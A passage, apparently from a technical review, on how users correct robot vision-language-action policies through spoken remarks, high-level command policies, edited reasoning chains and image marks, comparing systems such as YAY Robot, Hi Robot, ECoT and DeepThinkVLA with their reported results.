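Results on finer corrections are mixed. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) showed videos of failed runs to GPT-5 mini and asked it how the robot should have moved differently, by how much and when. Its corrections didn't rescue any runs in up to ten attempts, while a person's corrections rescued 65 of 139 failed runs on tasks the policy had trained on. But GPT-5 mini is a small model and worked from video alone. Zhang and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 a table of the movements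 the robot had commanded and those it had actually made. They had trained the policy to use such feedback, and when a constant error pushed every movement off course, the model's feedback raised the success rate from 9% to 87%.

People can also notice things that the cameras don't show clearly. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) gives the example of a gripper that releases an object too far above a surface because of a depth measurement error. A person sees the gap immediately, but a model relying on camera images can easily miss it.

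The third alternative replaced the language embeddings with arbitrary codes, one for each of the 1,054 commands in the bag-packing data. Success rates fell, as they did when arbitrary numbers replaced RT-H's phrases, and the model sometimes chose commands that made no sense. The model had to learn each code separately, and 192 of the 1,054 commands appeared only once or twice.

### What a free vocabulary costs

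YAY Robot uses the operators' own words as labels, so its labels can mention objects and purposes, unlike RT-H's. A user can tell the robot to "use the sponge to open the bag wider" or, while it is scooping M&M's, say "I want less".

Someone has to speak and demonstrate all of this first. These are the demonstrations that Shi and colleagues collected before any user gave a correction:

| | Bag packing | Trail mix | Plate cleaning |
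|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1,170 | 317 | 265 |
| Narrated segments | 41,517 | 7,008 | 3,236 |
| Different commands | 1,054 | 104 | 33 |
| Commands used at least three times | 862 | 47 | 25 |

Each bag-packing demonstration lasted 40 to 100 seconds, so the full set took roughly 13 to 33 hours of teleoperation for a single task. RT-H needed far more demonstrations, but they covered many tasks and required no narration. SRT-H needed about as much data as bag packing. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset for the same stage of gallbladder surgery, contains more than 18,000 short demonstrations, including recoveries, and about 20 hours of recordings.

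The number of commands also overstates how many things the robot can do. The list that Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4V includes "put the sponge into the bag", "put the sponge in the bag" and "insert the sponge into the bag", which all mean the same thing. This variety does make the robot less dependent on exact wording. But if a user asks for an unfamiliar movement, the robot will still move in some way, because the low-level policy always outputs actions and cannot ask what the user meant.

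New users are likely to run into this limit. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) describes the language in robot training data as much narrower and more repetitive than ordinary speech. In the user study of *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, one participant told the robot to "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf". That system turned such sentences into changes to the robot's policy. YAY Robot could follow the same instruction only if it had learned a similar movement from its demonstrations.

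Adding a spoken-style correction to a policy's instruction can lower its success rate if the policy was not trained on demonstrations of corrections. Zhang and colleagues tested such a policy in runs where a random constant error disturbed its movements. When they added phrases such as "push right, slightly" to its instructions, its success rate fell from 42% to 16%.

Kwon and colleagues avoid the need for such data by converting the user's sentence into a numerical adjustment to the policy's actions. "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" adds a downward push between the first and second seconds of the run. They tested this on a real arm that was missing its grasps because its base had been moved. With familiar objects, one corrective sentence for each series of ten trials that had gone wrong raised the arm's successes from 10 to 30 out of 30. The method works when the robot has the right target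 and plan but moves too far or not far enough. It didn't help with folding a shirt, which the robot failed to do in all 30 trials both with and without the correction. In simulation, more than 70% of the instructions on which the policies failed involved a wrong target or a faulty plan. Unlike a push, a spoken subtask command can direct the robot to a different bowl, provided the low-level policy has learned to follow the command.

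## Letting the robot interpret a user's remark

YAY Robot sends the user's words straight to the low-level policy, so the user has to name a movement that the robot has learned. But people often say only what is wrong and expect the listener to figure out what to do. For example, a user might tell a robot clearing a table, "That's not trash", without naming a movement or an object. The robot then has to work out that "that" means the bowl in its gripper and that the bowl should stay on the table.

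Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), at the company Physical Intelligence, built a system for such interjections in *Hi Robot*. The high-level policy, a vision-language model, combines the user's words with the current camera images and writes a new subtask command. The low-level policy receives only this command.

### From "that's not trash" to an open gripper

Both levels start from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, which has three billion parameters. The high-level policy is a copy fine-tuned to write commands. The low-level policy is π0, a VLA that adds a component for continuous motor actions to PaliGemma. In the notation used so far:

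$$z_t \sim \pi_h(z \mid I_t, \ell_t) \qquad\qquad A_t \sim \pi_l(A \mid I_t, q_t, z_t)$$

Here $I_t$ stands for the camera images, $\ell_t$ for what the user has said, $q_t$ for the joint and gripper positions, $z_t$ for the subtask command, and $A_t$ for the action chunk. A remark changes $\ell_t$ and can affect $A_t$ only through $z_t$.

In one of the runs that Shi and colleagues show, the user had asked the robot to clean up only the trash and leave the dishes:

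1. The high-level policy writes "pick up plastic bowl". This is a mistake, because the bowl is a dish, but the low-level policy carries it out.
2. The user says "that's not trash" into a lapel microphone, and Whisper transcribes it.
3. The high-level policy normally writes a new command once a second. A remark makes it run immediately.
4. From the words and the images, it writes a reply, "Whoops, sorry", and a command, "open gripper".
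5. The software removes the reply from the command and plays it through a speech synthesizer. Replies are optional, and many commands come without one.
6. The low-level policy receives "open gripper" and puts the bowl back down.
7. Once the robot has done what the remark asked, the user can signal that it may return to the earlier task. In this run, it went on to pick up a chip bag and put it in the trash.

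The fourth step requires the images. If the gripper were holding a paper cup, the same three words would refer to the cup, and a model that received only text couldn't distinguish the two cases.

### Training on invented remarks

The high-level policy needs many examples to learn this step, each pairing a remark and a scene with the right command. Recording them would require people to interrupt a robot thousands of times, so Shi and colleagues had a larger vision-language model generate the remarks.

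They started with ordinary teleoperated demonstrations and cut them into skills of one to three seconds, each with a label such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". A program also extracted small movements, such as "move the right arm to the left", from the recorded actions, much as RT-H's labeling program does. The larger model then received the images, the label of the current skill and the labels of the skills before it. Its task was to invent something a user could have said that would lead to this skill, along with a reply from the robot:

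$$(\ell_t, u_t) \sim p_{\text{gen}}(\ell, u \mid I_t, z_0, \ldots, z_{t-1}, z_t, \mathcal{P})$$

The reply is $u_t$, and $\mathcal{P}$ is a written prompt that describes the task and the kind of exchange to invent. For picking up lettuce, the generated request might be "Can you add some lettuce for me?" Shi and colleagues asked for several kinds of exchange, including requests not to do something, corrections that depend on the state of the task, and constraints such as "I'm lactose intolerant".

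Given a command, the larger model writes a remark that could have led to it, and the high-level policy then trains to predict the command from the remark and the images. Writing a remark is easier than interpreting one because the command is already known, and any sensible remark that leads to it will work. The command comes from a real demonstration, so it suits the scene and the low-level policy has trained on it. Nobody has to record corrections, whereas YAY Robot's operators had to demonstrate recoveries from mistakes.

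However, the examples show what a human operator did next and omit the low-level policy's own failed attempts, so the high-level policy doesn't learn from them which commands the low-level policy can carry out. It may therefore repeat a command that keeps failing, as YAY Robot's high-level policy can. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that each level gets information about the other's abilities only from the training examples.

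They also don't train on the interjections that people make while using the robot, so the same mistake can return in the next run.

### How often the commands were right

Shi and colleagues tested Hi Robot on clearing a table, making sandwiches and fetching groceries from a shelf. They ran 20 trials of each method per task, and the person scoring the trials didn't know which method was running. Instruction accuracy is the share of the high-level policy's commands that fit both the user's wishes and the scene. Task progress is the share of objects that end up in the right place or arrangement.

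The paper shows the results only as bar charts, but Physical Intelligence's *Teaching Robots to Listen and Think Harder* (2025) gives the numbers. Each cell shows accuracy first and progress second:

| Method | Table | Sandwich | Groceries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat VLA (π0 without a high-level policy) | 36% / 61% | 34% / 42% | 39% / 28% | 36% / 44% |
| GPT-4o writes the commands | 35% / 63% | 13% / 56% | 41% / 72% | 30% / 64% |
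| Hi Robot | 74% / 77% | 83% / 80% | 72% / 85% | 76% / 81% |
| Human expert writes the commands | 100% / 82% | 100% / 92% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 89% |

GPT-4o used the same low-level policy and chose from a list of that policy's most common skills. Although GPT-4o was much larger than Hi Robot's model, it often lost track of the situation once the robot began to move. It told the robot to pick up new objects while the gripper was full, and once wrote "pick up bermuda triangle". When a user said "no, not that", GPT-4o chose "pick up chopstick", while Hi Robot apologized and opened the gripper.

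The flat VLA received the user's words directly and didn't react to remarks made during the task. Its accuracy score is less exact than the others because it writes no commands, so the scorer had to infer its intentions from its movements. But later work found the same weakness in many other policies. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)*, tested 13 VLA configurations in simulation. On average, the configurations completed 95.8% of the original object-handling tasks, but only 1.6% when the instruction switched to a different object partway through.

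A high-level policy doesn't solve this problem by itself. Li, Liu and colleagues point out in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) that systems such as Hi Robot and YAY Robot rely on the low-level policy to follow each new command. Hi Robot's low-level policy usually followed commands, since it reached 89% progress when an expert gave them. This may be because its demonstrations contain a new command every few seconds, while the policies that Li and colleagues studied had learned from episodes with a single instruction.

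The expert's results also show how much progress is lost in the interpreting step. With the same low-level policy, Hi Robot's progress was only 8 points below the expert's, although about a quarter of its commands were wrong. Many wrong commands therefore did little lasting harm. One likely reason is that the high-level policy chooses again after a second, often before the arm has finished the wrong skill. The expert still fell 11 points short of perfect progress, because of either the low-level policy or physical difficulty. Shi and colleagues call the low-level policy's execution nearly flawless under human command, which is generous for the table task, where progress was 82%.

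These scores cover whole trials, including the initial request and all the routine steps. The paper gives no separate success rate for interjections.

### What the invented remarks and the separate step contribute

Two further comparisons each remove one part of the system. Without the invented remarks, the high-level policy still chose commands that suited the images, but it ignored remarks such as "this is not trash" and put pickles on sandwiches for users who had said they didn't want them. The charts in *Hi Robot* show average gaps of 46% and 39% between this version and the full system. If these are percentage points of accuracy and progress, in that order, this version scored about 30% and 42%, no better than the flat VLA.

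The second version kept the invented remarks but used them to train a flat VLA, with no separate step for writing commands. It often went back to clearing every item from the table. The marked gaps of 34% and 19% would put it at about 42% accuracy and 62% progress.

So the separate step helped little without examples of remarks to interpret, and the examples helped much less without the separate step. Physical Intelligence offers a plausible explanation for the second result. Vision-language models can already answer questions about images in words, and writing the next command is a task of this kind. A flat VLA has to turn the remark directly into motor actions, which its earlier training didn't cover.

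Shi and colleagues describe the version without invented remarks as a more advanced form of YAY Robot. That description applies only to how YAY Robot chooses its own commands, so the comparison doesn't measure how well direct override works.

### Direct override or interpretation

The best available comparison between the two approaches comes from the human expert, who in effect overrode every command by typing. The expert's commands were all correct, and the robot made more progress with them than with Hi Robot's own. But the expert, like the operators who corrected YAY Robot, knew which commands the low-level policy could follow, which an ordinary user doesn't know.

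Interpretation lets people speak more freely, but the robot may misunderstand them. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robix*, measured interpretation separately. Robix, from ByteDance, is a high-level policy that plans, talks to the user and sends commands to a separate low-level controller. Its training data include interruptions such as "Hold on. I still need it", inserted at random points in recorded tasks. The robot should respond by stopping or changing the plan, after putting the object back if it has already grasped it.

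On 110 test examples with interruptions, GPT-4o chose a correct next command 44.8% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.9%, and the largest version of Robix 92.5%. These examples came from the same synthetic data as Robix's training examples, which gave Robix an advantage. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro was much smaller, 86.8% to 83.8%, on acted-out scenarios with new tasks and objects, which covered many kinds of instruction. The general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

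More written reasoning didn't always help with interruptions. A smaller version of Robix scored 91.5% on them when it chose commands without reasoning first, 84.2% when it reasoned first, and 78.6% after further training by reinforcement learning, although that training improved its score on the new scenarios.

The choice between the two approaches also depends on the kind of mistake. The remarks Shi and colleagues list for their tests are about what the user wants: "leave the rest", "that's all, no more", "I also want some KitKat". Interpretation suits these well because the user doesn't have to break the wish down into robot commands. Their introduction also mentions feedback about movement, such as "get lower", but the paper gives no results for such remarks. If a gripper is about to miss, the user can see which way it should move, so having a second model interpret the remark adds a chance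 of error with little benefit.

### Interpreting and acting in one model

Shi and colleagues suggested combining the two levels in one model, and others have since done so. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that π0.5, the successor to π0, writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then produces the actions for it. *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025) describes a model that takes spoken instructions and accepts interruptions while it moves a simulated arm.

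The best-documented system of this kind is *OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai and colleagues, 2025), which is built on π0. At each decision point, the model first outputs a marker that means either "reason" or "act". After "reason", it writes a description of the scene, a plan, a summary of what it has done, and the next step. After "act", it produces an action chunk based on its latest reasoning. The software adds any remark from the user to the instruction and keeps it there for the rest of the task.

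In one test, the robot was mixing a cocktail and had picked up orange vodka when the user asked for the lemon-flavored one. The model wrote that it needed to put down the orange vodka and fetch the lemon vodka, and then did so. Because its text also records the plan and the finished steps, it could then continue making the drink. Lin and colleagues compared the model with a two-model system inspired by Hi Robot, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote commands for a fine-tuned π0. That system picked up the lemon vodka but didn't finish the cocktail.

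OneTwoVLA handled all 20 interactions in this comparison correctly, and the two-model system handled 13. OneTwoVLA had trained on demonstrations with exchanges of this kind, while Gemini had no training on these tasks, so the result doesn't show that one model is better than two. Hi Robot's large lead over GPT-4o shows how much such training can matter even when the levels stay separate. Many of the exchanges tested whether the robot would ask a question, such as which cocktail the user wanted, and didn't require it to abandon a movement.

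New remarks were harder for OneTwoVLA, which succeeded 72.5% of the time on 20 kinds of interaction missing from the robot data, after additional training on 16,000 synthetic examples of images with instructions and reasoning. Without these examples, it failed to interpret the new remarks. (72.5% of 20 isn't a whole number, so there must have been more than 20 trials or partial credit.) Synthetic language was also decisive in Hi Robot, but OneTwoVLA's examples were mostly about finding objects and planning tasks, and only some involved an exchange with a user.

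OneTwoVLA also has to stop moving for two to three seconds whenever it reasons. This pause matters little when a user changes their mind about a drink, but it can be a problem if the robot is already pouring.

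## Rewriting the reasoning chain

In OneTwoVLA, a user's remark becomes part of the instruction, and the model then writes its own reasoning. A person can also edit the reasoning directly, which is most useful when the robot has misunderstood the scene. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen et al., 2024) describes a run in which the robot had to pick up a screwdriver but reached for a hammer. The cause was visible in the reasoning chain, which listed the hammer as a screwdriver. A person could steer the arm away from the hammer with a new motion phrase, but by rewriting the chain they can also give the location of the real screwdriver.

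### What the chain contains

Zawalski and colleagues call their method embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT). Their policy writes six parts in a fixed order and then outputs an action. In one of their examples, the robot is putting a mushroom in a cup:

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | the instruction in the policy's own words | put the mushroom in the white cup |
| Plan | all the steps | go to the mushroom, pick it up, go to the cup, put it in |
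| Subtask | the current step and a reason for it | move to the cup, because the gripper has the mushroom |
| Movement | a short motion phrase and a reason for it | move down, because the cup is below the arm |
| Gripper | its position in the image, in pixels | [111, 61] |
| Objects | each object's name and two corners of a box around it | white cup [124, 25, 176, 113] |

Software generated all the chains used for training. A vision-language model described each scene, and an object detector drew the boxes. A program worked out the motion phrase from the robot's position four steps later, much as RT-H's labeling program does. Gemini then used the instruction, scene description and motion phrases to write a plan and matching reasons. Labeling took seven days for the dataset, which has 2.5 million steps from 60,000 demonstrations on a small WidowX arm.

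Writing the chain helped the robot even without human corrections. From the usual camera angle, ECoT succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 44% for a version of OpenVLA, a VLA that maps images and instructions directly to actions. From a new camera angle, the rates were 64% and 30%. Both policies used the same base model and robot data. A version that wrote only about subtasks, without movements or positions, succeeded in 48% of trials from either angle.

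### How an edit can reach the motors

The policy writes its chain one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the tokens before it. The action comes last, as a few more tokens. If $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ are the parts of the chain, then

$$\pi(a, z_1, \ldots, z_K \mid o, g) = \pi(a \mid o, g, z_1, \ldots, z_K)\,\prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi(z_k \mid o, g, z_1, \ldots, z_{k-1})$$

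If a person replaces "move down" with "move forward" in the fourth part, the policy computes the action from a context that contains the new phrase. If the policy also rewrites the gripper and object positions, these depend on the new phrase too. The task, plan and subtask stay the same because they come before the edit.

The order of the parts therefore limits what an edit can do. ECoT generates the object boxes after the movement phrase, so correcting the cup's box could change the action but not the movement phrase. For speed, Zawalski and colleagues also trained a version that generates the boxes right after the plan, where a corrected box could also influence the subtask and the movement phrase. They didn't test such edits. On a set of 106 trials without corrections, this version succeeded in 60%, compared with 69% for the original order.

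As with other intermediate text, the policy may still ignore the chain and rely on the image and the instruction. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) strictly define when a policy depends on its chain. If someone changes the decision in a driving model's chain from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, and the image must not be able to restore the old action by a separate route. They point out that a policy can write chains that match its actions perfectly and still compute those actions some other way, so reading the chain can't establish that the policy depends on it.

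This definition is stricter than necessary for a robot arm. A correction only has to change the movement in the intended direction. The arm still needs the image to determine how far to move, as RT-H does when it carries out a motion phrase.

### One remark per run

Zawalski and colleagues tested corrections on three of ECoT's hardest kinds of task: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up an object that isn't yellow. The operator could interrupt each run once with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner" or "release the mushroom now!"

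ChatGPT wrote a new chain from a prompt containing the task, the policy's latest chain, the operator's remark and five worked examples. In the mushroom task, the policy had written that the cup was below the arm and that the arm should move down. The operator said, "no, the cup is actually in front of the gripper." A suitable new chain would keep the task and the plan, say that the cup is in front of the gripper, and end with "move forward". The policy used the new chain for five steps and then went back to writing its own.

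The prompt contained only text, so ChatGPT couldn't check the operator's remark against the scene. When the operator said "the cup is tall", ChatGPT had to infer from the words alone that the arm should probably go higher. It also had to produce only the parts of the chain from the task to the movement, not the gripper and object positions, so the screwdriver's location entered the chain in words rather than as a corrected bounding box.

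With one remark per run, the success rate on these tasks rose from 32% to 80%. Zawalski and colleagues chose the tasks because ECoT had done badly on them, and they appear to have taken the 32% from those earlier runs. When tasks are chosen for low scores, the scores tend to rise somewhat on a second attempt even without help, but this is unlikely to explain a gain of 48 percentage points.

The result suggests that five steps of correction were often enough to keep the policy from repeating its mistake. Once the gripper is close to the right object, the policy can finish by itself because the next images look more like the successful demonstrations. Kwon and colleagues give the same explanation for their corrections, some of which changed the robot's movement for only half a second or less.

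### New information or a better channel

A remark can help because it adds information the policy lacked, such as which object is the screwdriver. It can also help because that information is more useful in the reasoning chain than in the instruction. To compare the two placements, Zawalski and colleagues also gave OpenVLA and RT-2-X one remark per run. These policies don't generate a reasoning chain, so ChatGPT rewrote their instructions to include the remark. Neither improved as much as ECoT did.

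All three policies received the same kind of help, so the new information alone doesn't explain ECoT's larger gain. But the policies differ in more than how they receive that help. RT-2-X has 55 billion parameters to ECoT's seven billion, and it was trained on different data. OpenVLA is a closer match, but its training instructions described whole tasks, so they would not have prepared it for a phrase like "move right". ECoT was trained to act on such phrases at every step.

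The tasks were also especially hard for ECoT. From the usual camera angle and without help, ECoT put the mushroom in the tall cup in 30% of trials, compared with 80% for OpenVLA. OpenVLA therefore had less room to improve on that task, at least from that angle.

A cleaner test would use ECoT in both sets of runs. In one set, ChatGPT would put the remark into the instruction and ECoT would write its own chain. In the other, ChatGPT would rewrite the chain. If both sets did equally well, the advantage would come from training on reasoning, and editing the chain would add nothing. Zawalski and colleagues don't report this comparison.

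### A correct chain with a wrong instruction

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) changed only the reasoning text and kept the policy the same. They used DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter model that writes a reasoning chain, outputs ten actions, and then writes a new chain. They tested it on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks such as turning on a stove or putting a wine bottle on a rack.

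To make an instruction wrong, a program replaced the names of objects in it. "Turn on the stove", for example, became "turn on the cream cheese box". The researchers then compared what happened when the policy wrote its chain from this instruction with what happened when it received a correct chain:

| Instruction | Reasoning chain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
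| Wrong object | written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The correct chains came from DeepThinkVLA itself. Every ten steps, the researchers ran the model on the current image and the correct instruction, kept the chain and threw away the actions. They then ran it again on the same image with the wrong instruction and the saved chain. The robot carried out the actions from this second run, so the correct instruction could affect its movements only through the chain.

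Each row of the table covers 600 runs, 60 of each task, from varying starting positions. Before running the last condition, the researchers wrote down which test they would use and what result they expected. The test compared the second and third rows task by task. All ten tasks improved, which would happen only about once in a thousand if the correct chain made no difference.

The improvement varied widely by task. The success rate rose from 3.3% to 90.0% for turning on the stove and from 30.0% to 93.3% for putting the cream cheese in the bowl, but only from 0% to 10.0% for putting the wine bottle on the rack.

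Trinh and colleagues expected the correct chain to recover nearly all of the success lost to the wrong instruction, leaving a shortfall of 5 to 15 percentage points. The actual shortfall was 38.0 points. The chain recovered a little more than half of the loss, which contradicts their hypothesis that the chain alone determines which object the robot goes for.

They list several possible reasons for the shortfall, which their experiment can't separate:

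- The wrong instruction may still influence the actions directly.
- Two texts that contradict each other may confuse the policy, whatever each of them contains. An instruction with different wording but the same meaning would help to test this.
- Inserting a chain may itself disturb the policy. The inserted chains had doubled start and end markers, which the policy doesn't normally see. In the one situation the researchers checked, reinserting the policy's own chain changed the next action by up to about a quarter of its largest movement component. They didn't measure the effect on whole runs.

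The 47.8-point improvement also has two possible sources, because the researchers removed a wrong chain and added a correct one at the same time. A run with the wrong instruction and an empty chain would show how much of the improvement comes from the removal alone.

This experiment isolates the effect of the reasoning chain better than the ECoT test does. The policy, the wrong instruction and the starting positions were the same in both conditions, so the difference in results must come from the chain or the way the researchers inserted it. Only the inserted chain named the right goal, so the insertion method alone couldn't have steered the robot towards it. However, the result doesn't show that editing the chain works better than correcting the instruction. If a user notices a wrong instruction before the robot starts, correcting it is simpler and would bring the success rate back to about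 97%.

The experiment also differs from a human correction. The robot had the correct chain from the first step, and the researchers renewed it every ten steps until the run ended, so the robot never had to abandon a half-finished wrong task. Zhang and colleagues found that abandoning such a task is the main difficulty when an instruction changes partway through. The chain also came from a model that had the correct instruction, so the chain had no human errors or omissions.

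### Why the goal has to come from language

Trinh and colleagues chose LIBERO-Goal because its ten tasks all take place in the same scene. The stove, bowl, wine bottle and cabinet are always there, so the image doesn't show which task the robot should do. If the instruction is wrong, the robot can get that information only from a correct reasoning chain.

In the other three LIBERO sets, the policy can infer more from the image or from what the tasks have in common. Every LIBERO-Object task involves putting an item in a basket, and language only determines which item. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, and language determines which of two identical bowls. LIBERO-Long has nine scenes for ten tasks, so a policy that recognizes the scene can usually tell what to do without the instruction. A corrected chain should make less difference in these sets because it mostly repeats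 information the policy already has.

The repair results cover only LIBERO-Goal, so this remains a prediction for the other sets. Wrong chains can also mislead the robot. They did the most damage in LIBERO-Goal, which fits the same explanation.

Real tasks vary in the same way. On a table with one cup and one saucer, a robot may need few words to do the right thing. A cluttered kitchen counter allows dozens of tasks, and the robot can tell which one the user wants only through language.

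### When a correct chain makes little difference

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee et al., 2026) tested DeepThinkVLA with correct instructions. The policy succeeded in 86 of 100 simulated runs with its own chains, in 89 of the same runs with correct chains, and in 91 with no chain. None of these differences is statistically significant. Because the policy failed only 14 runs with its own chains, the test could have missed a small benefit from correcting them, but not one as large as in the LIBERO-Goal experiment.

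A larger test gave a similar result. Karnik and colleagues trained a second model to predict, while DeepThinkVLA was still writing, whether the finished chain would be correct. If an error looked likely, this model steered the next words towards a better chain. The accuracy of statements about whether the robot was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the success rate over 1,509 runs hardly changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%. The steering did affect the robot, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

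When the policy's reasoning chain included a plan to grasp or release something, the gripper's fingers moved the right way during the next ten actions in only 9.0% of cases. In 14.9% they moved the wrong way, and in the rest they barely moved. This measure probably makes the policy look worse than it is, because a chain may include a grasp that is still several seconds away. But a delay doesn't explain why the gripper so often closed when the plan was to open it.

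These results are compatible with those of Trinh and colleagues. In their experiment, the policy could get the goal only from the chain. Here, the goal was already in the instruction, and the corrections were mostly about things visible to the camera, such as whether the gripper was empty. DeepThinkVLA seems to rely on its chain to choose what to do when its instruction is misleading, but much less for the details of the movement.

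The ECoT robot also had correct instructions, yet its success rate rose by 48 points. One possible reason is that the operators' remarks contained information the policy couldn't get from the image, such as which of several unfamiliar objects was the screwdriver. Another is that ECoT depends more on its chain than DeepThinkVLA does. Testing both policies with the same edits would help decide between these explanations.

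Policies differ in how strongly they respond. Karnik and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one scene, the model was turning left and the arrow was yellow, but it reasoned that it could drive on because the light for going straight was green. With the corrected reasoning, it slowed to a stop, and its best predicted path was an average of 2.02 meters from the recorded one, down from 8.83 meters. In simulated drives on the 300 hardest clips, automatic steering of the reasoning lowered the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%.

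GraspVLA, a policy for picking up objects, is an extreme case. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier test that paired its reasoning chains with instructions for different tasks. The robot completed the task in the chain 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. A developer who wants users to correct a robot through its chain therefore has to test that robot's policy.

### Adding a point or a box

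Some information is hard to put into words. If three identical cups stand on a table, a click on the camera image identifies one of them more clearly than "the one slightly behind the other two." In *Guide, Think, Act*, Ling, Lian and colleagues (2026) built a policy that lets the user draw a point, a box or a path on the image instead of editing the reasoning chain. The policy receives the coordinates along with the instruction, then writes a chain that takes them into account, with a plan, the target's position and a rough path for the gripper.

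They compared these marks with detailed written instructions for the same policy in simulation:

| Help given to the policy | Unfamiliar objects | Several similar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instruction | 27.8% | 37.5% |
| Point on the image | 40.9% | 54.2% |
| Box on the image | 56.9% | 43.7% |

A box worked best for objects unfamiliar to the policy, and a point worked best when similar objects were close together, perhaps because a box can include part of a neighboring object. Drawing a path helped much less, raising the success rate from 27.8% to 30.5% on tasks where the robot had to avoid obstacles or follow a certain route.

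This comparison avoids the main problem with the ECoT test because it used the same policy throughout. But a point contains more exact information than a sentence, so the gain doesn't come only from the channel. The simulator supplied the points and boxes from its own record of the scene, so they were more accurate than a person's would be. Ling and colleagues also tested the policy on a real robot arm in four picking tasks, where points helped most with unfamiliar objects and with choosing among identical ones.

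### Keeping the instruction away from the low-level policy

The LIBERO-Goal experiment suggests that an instruction can compete with a corrected chain. YAY Robot and Hi Robot avoid this by giving the low-level policy only the command. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, a follow-up to ECoT by some of the same researchers, does the same. Its high-level policy writes its reasoning and then a command, which can be a subtask, a motion phrase or a position in the image.

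Rewriting the reasoning in this system can affect the arm only by changing the command, so a person might as well replace the command directly. In tests on a real WidowX arm, operators who could use any kind of command brought the success rate close to 100%. This result isn't directly comparable with ECoT's, because these operators could intervene repeatedly, while ECoT's could make only one remark per run. Commands that gave positions worked best for unfamiliar objects that the policy couldn't identify by name, and motion phrases worked best for tasks about spatial relations.

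The drawback is that a person who knows the screwdriver's location has to turn that fact into a command, unless the high-level policy generates the command from the corrected reasoning.

### Policies that leave no chain to edit

Writing a reasoning chain slows ECoT, which generates about 350 tokens per step, compared with seven for an action alone. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* that such a policy outputs only about one action per second, even on a fast processor with optimized software. They therefore trained policies on reasoning chains but had them skip the chain when controlling the robot, which made the policies about three times as fast.

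In one version, the model first learns to write reasoning chains and then to output actions without them. In another, called reasoning dropout, it learns both together, with the chain left out of some training examples. Both versions did better than a policy that had never trained on reasoning. In the standard test on LIBERO-90, a simulated benchmark with 90 tasks, reasoning dropout scored 89.4% without writing any chains, close to the 90.8% of a policy that wrote full ones.

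A policy that skips the chain also gives the user nothing to read or rewrite. On the real robot, where the tasks were more varied, the full chain still gave the best results. Without it, the reasoning-dropout policy more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle.

Reasoning dropout is a possible compromise, because developers can turn the chain back on. A robot could work quickly without a chain and start writing one when a user interrupts it. Chen and colleagues showed that the policy did better on the real robot with the chain turned on, but they didn't test whether it would follow a chain that a person had rewritten.

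## When the robot does not follow the corrected words

A corrected command only helps if the low-level policy turns the new words into the right movement. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* describes a robot that had to put a screw on a plate. The high-level model correctly wrote "grasp the screw", but the robot picked up a corn cob. The model had it release the corn and repeated the command, but the robot picked up the corn again. On the next attempt, it picked up a mushroom. The same command from a person would probably have failed too.

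### Why a correct instruction can fail

The policy may not follow the words. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) placed four blocks around a bowl and named one of them in each instruction. When they asked for the green cube or the long blue block, the robot picked up the wrong block every time.

The policy may lack the skill, and no wording will produce a movement that the robot hasn't learned. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that is asked to pour from a cup but can only pick things up and put them down.

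The policy may have the skill but not have learned the phrase for it. The robot that failed to "grasp the screw" did much better when the model could also give it directions or the screw's position in the camera image.

Finally, words may not be precise enough. RT-H's arm sometimes overshot because "move arm left" doesn't specify a distance. Similarly, "the bowl" doesn't make clear which of two identical bowls is meant.

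The policy needs demonstrations of a new movement only when it lacks a skill. The other problems can occur even when it has already learned every movement the task requires.

### Replacing the high-level policy with an expert

To test whether failures come from the choice of commands or from their execution, an expert who knows the robot can give all the commands while the low-level policy and the tasks stay the same. The difference between the robot's usual score and its score with the expert shows how much badly chosen commands lower the score. Any failures that remain with the expert come from the low-level policy, the limits of language, or the physical difficulty of the task.

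RT-H succeeded almost every time when a person corrected its phrases, so its main weakness was choosing the phrase. YAY Robot packed all three items in at most half of its trials even with a person's help, so a better high-level policy alone could not make it reliable. Hi Robot's execution was nearly flawless when an expert gave the commands, but about a quarter of its own commands were wrong, which suggests that interpretation is the part to improve. These scores can't be used to rank the low-level policies, because YAY Robot's score counts only fully packed bags, while Hi Robot's gives partial credit for each object.

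A low score on the test doesn't prove that the policy lacks a skill, because the expert may not have found the words that work. A high score can also mislead, because frequent steering can make a clumsy policy look capable. Operators of the steerable policy had to wait at least two seconds between commands, which reduced this second risk.

If the score with the expert is low, a few more trials can narrow down the cause:

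| What the expert tries | What happens | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one word, such as "red" to "blue", in the same scene | The robot does the same thing both times | It ignores the word |
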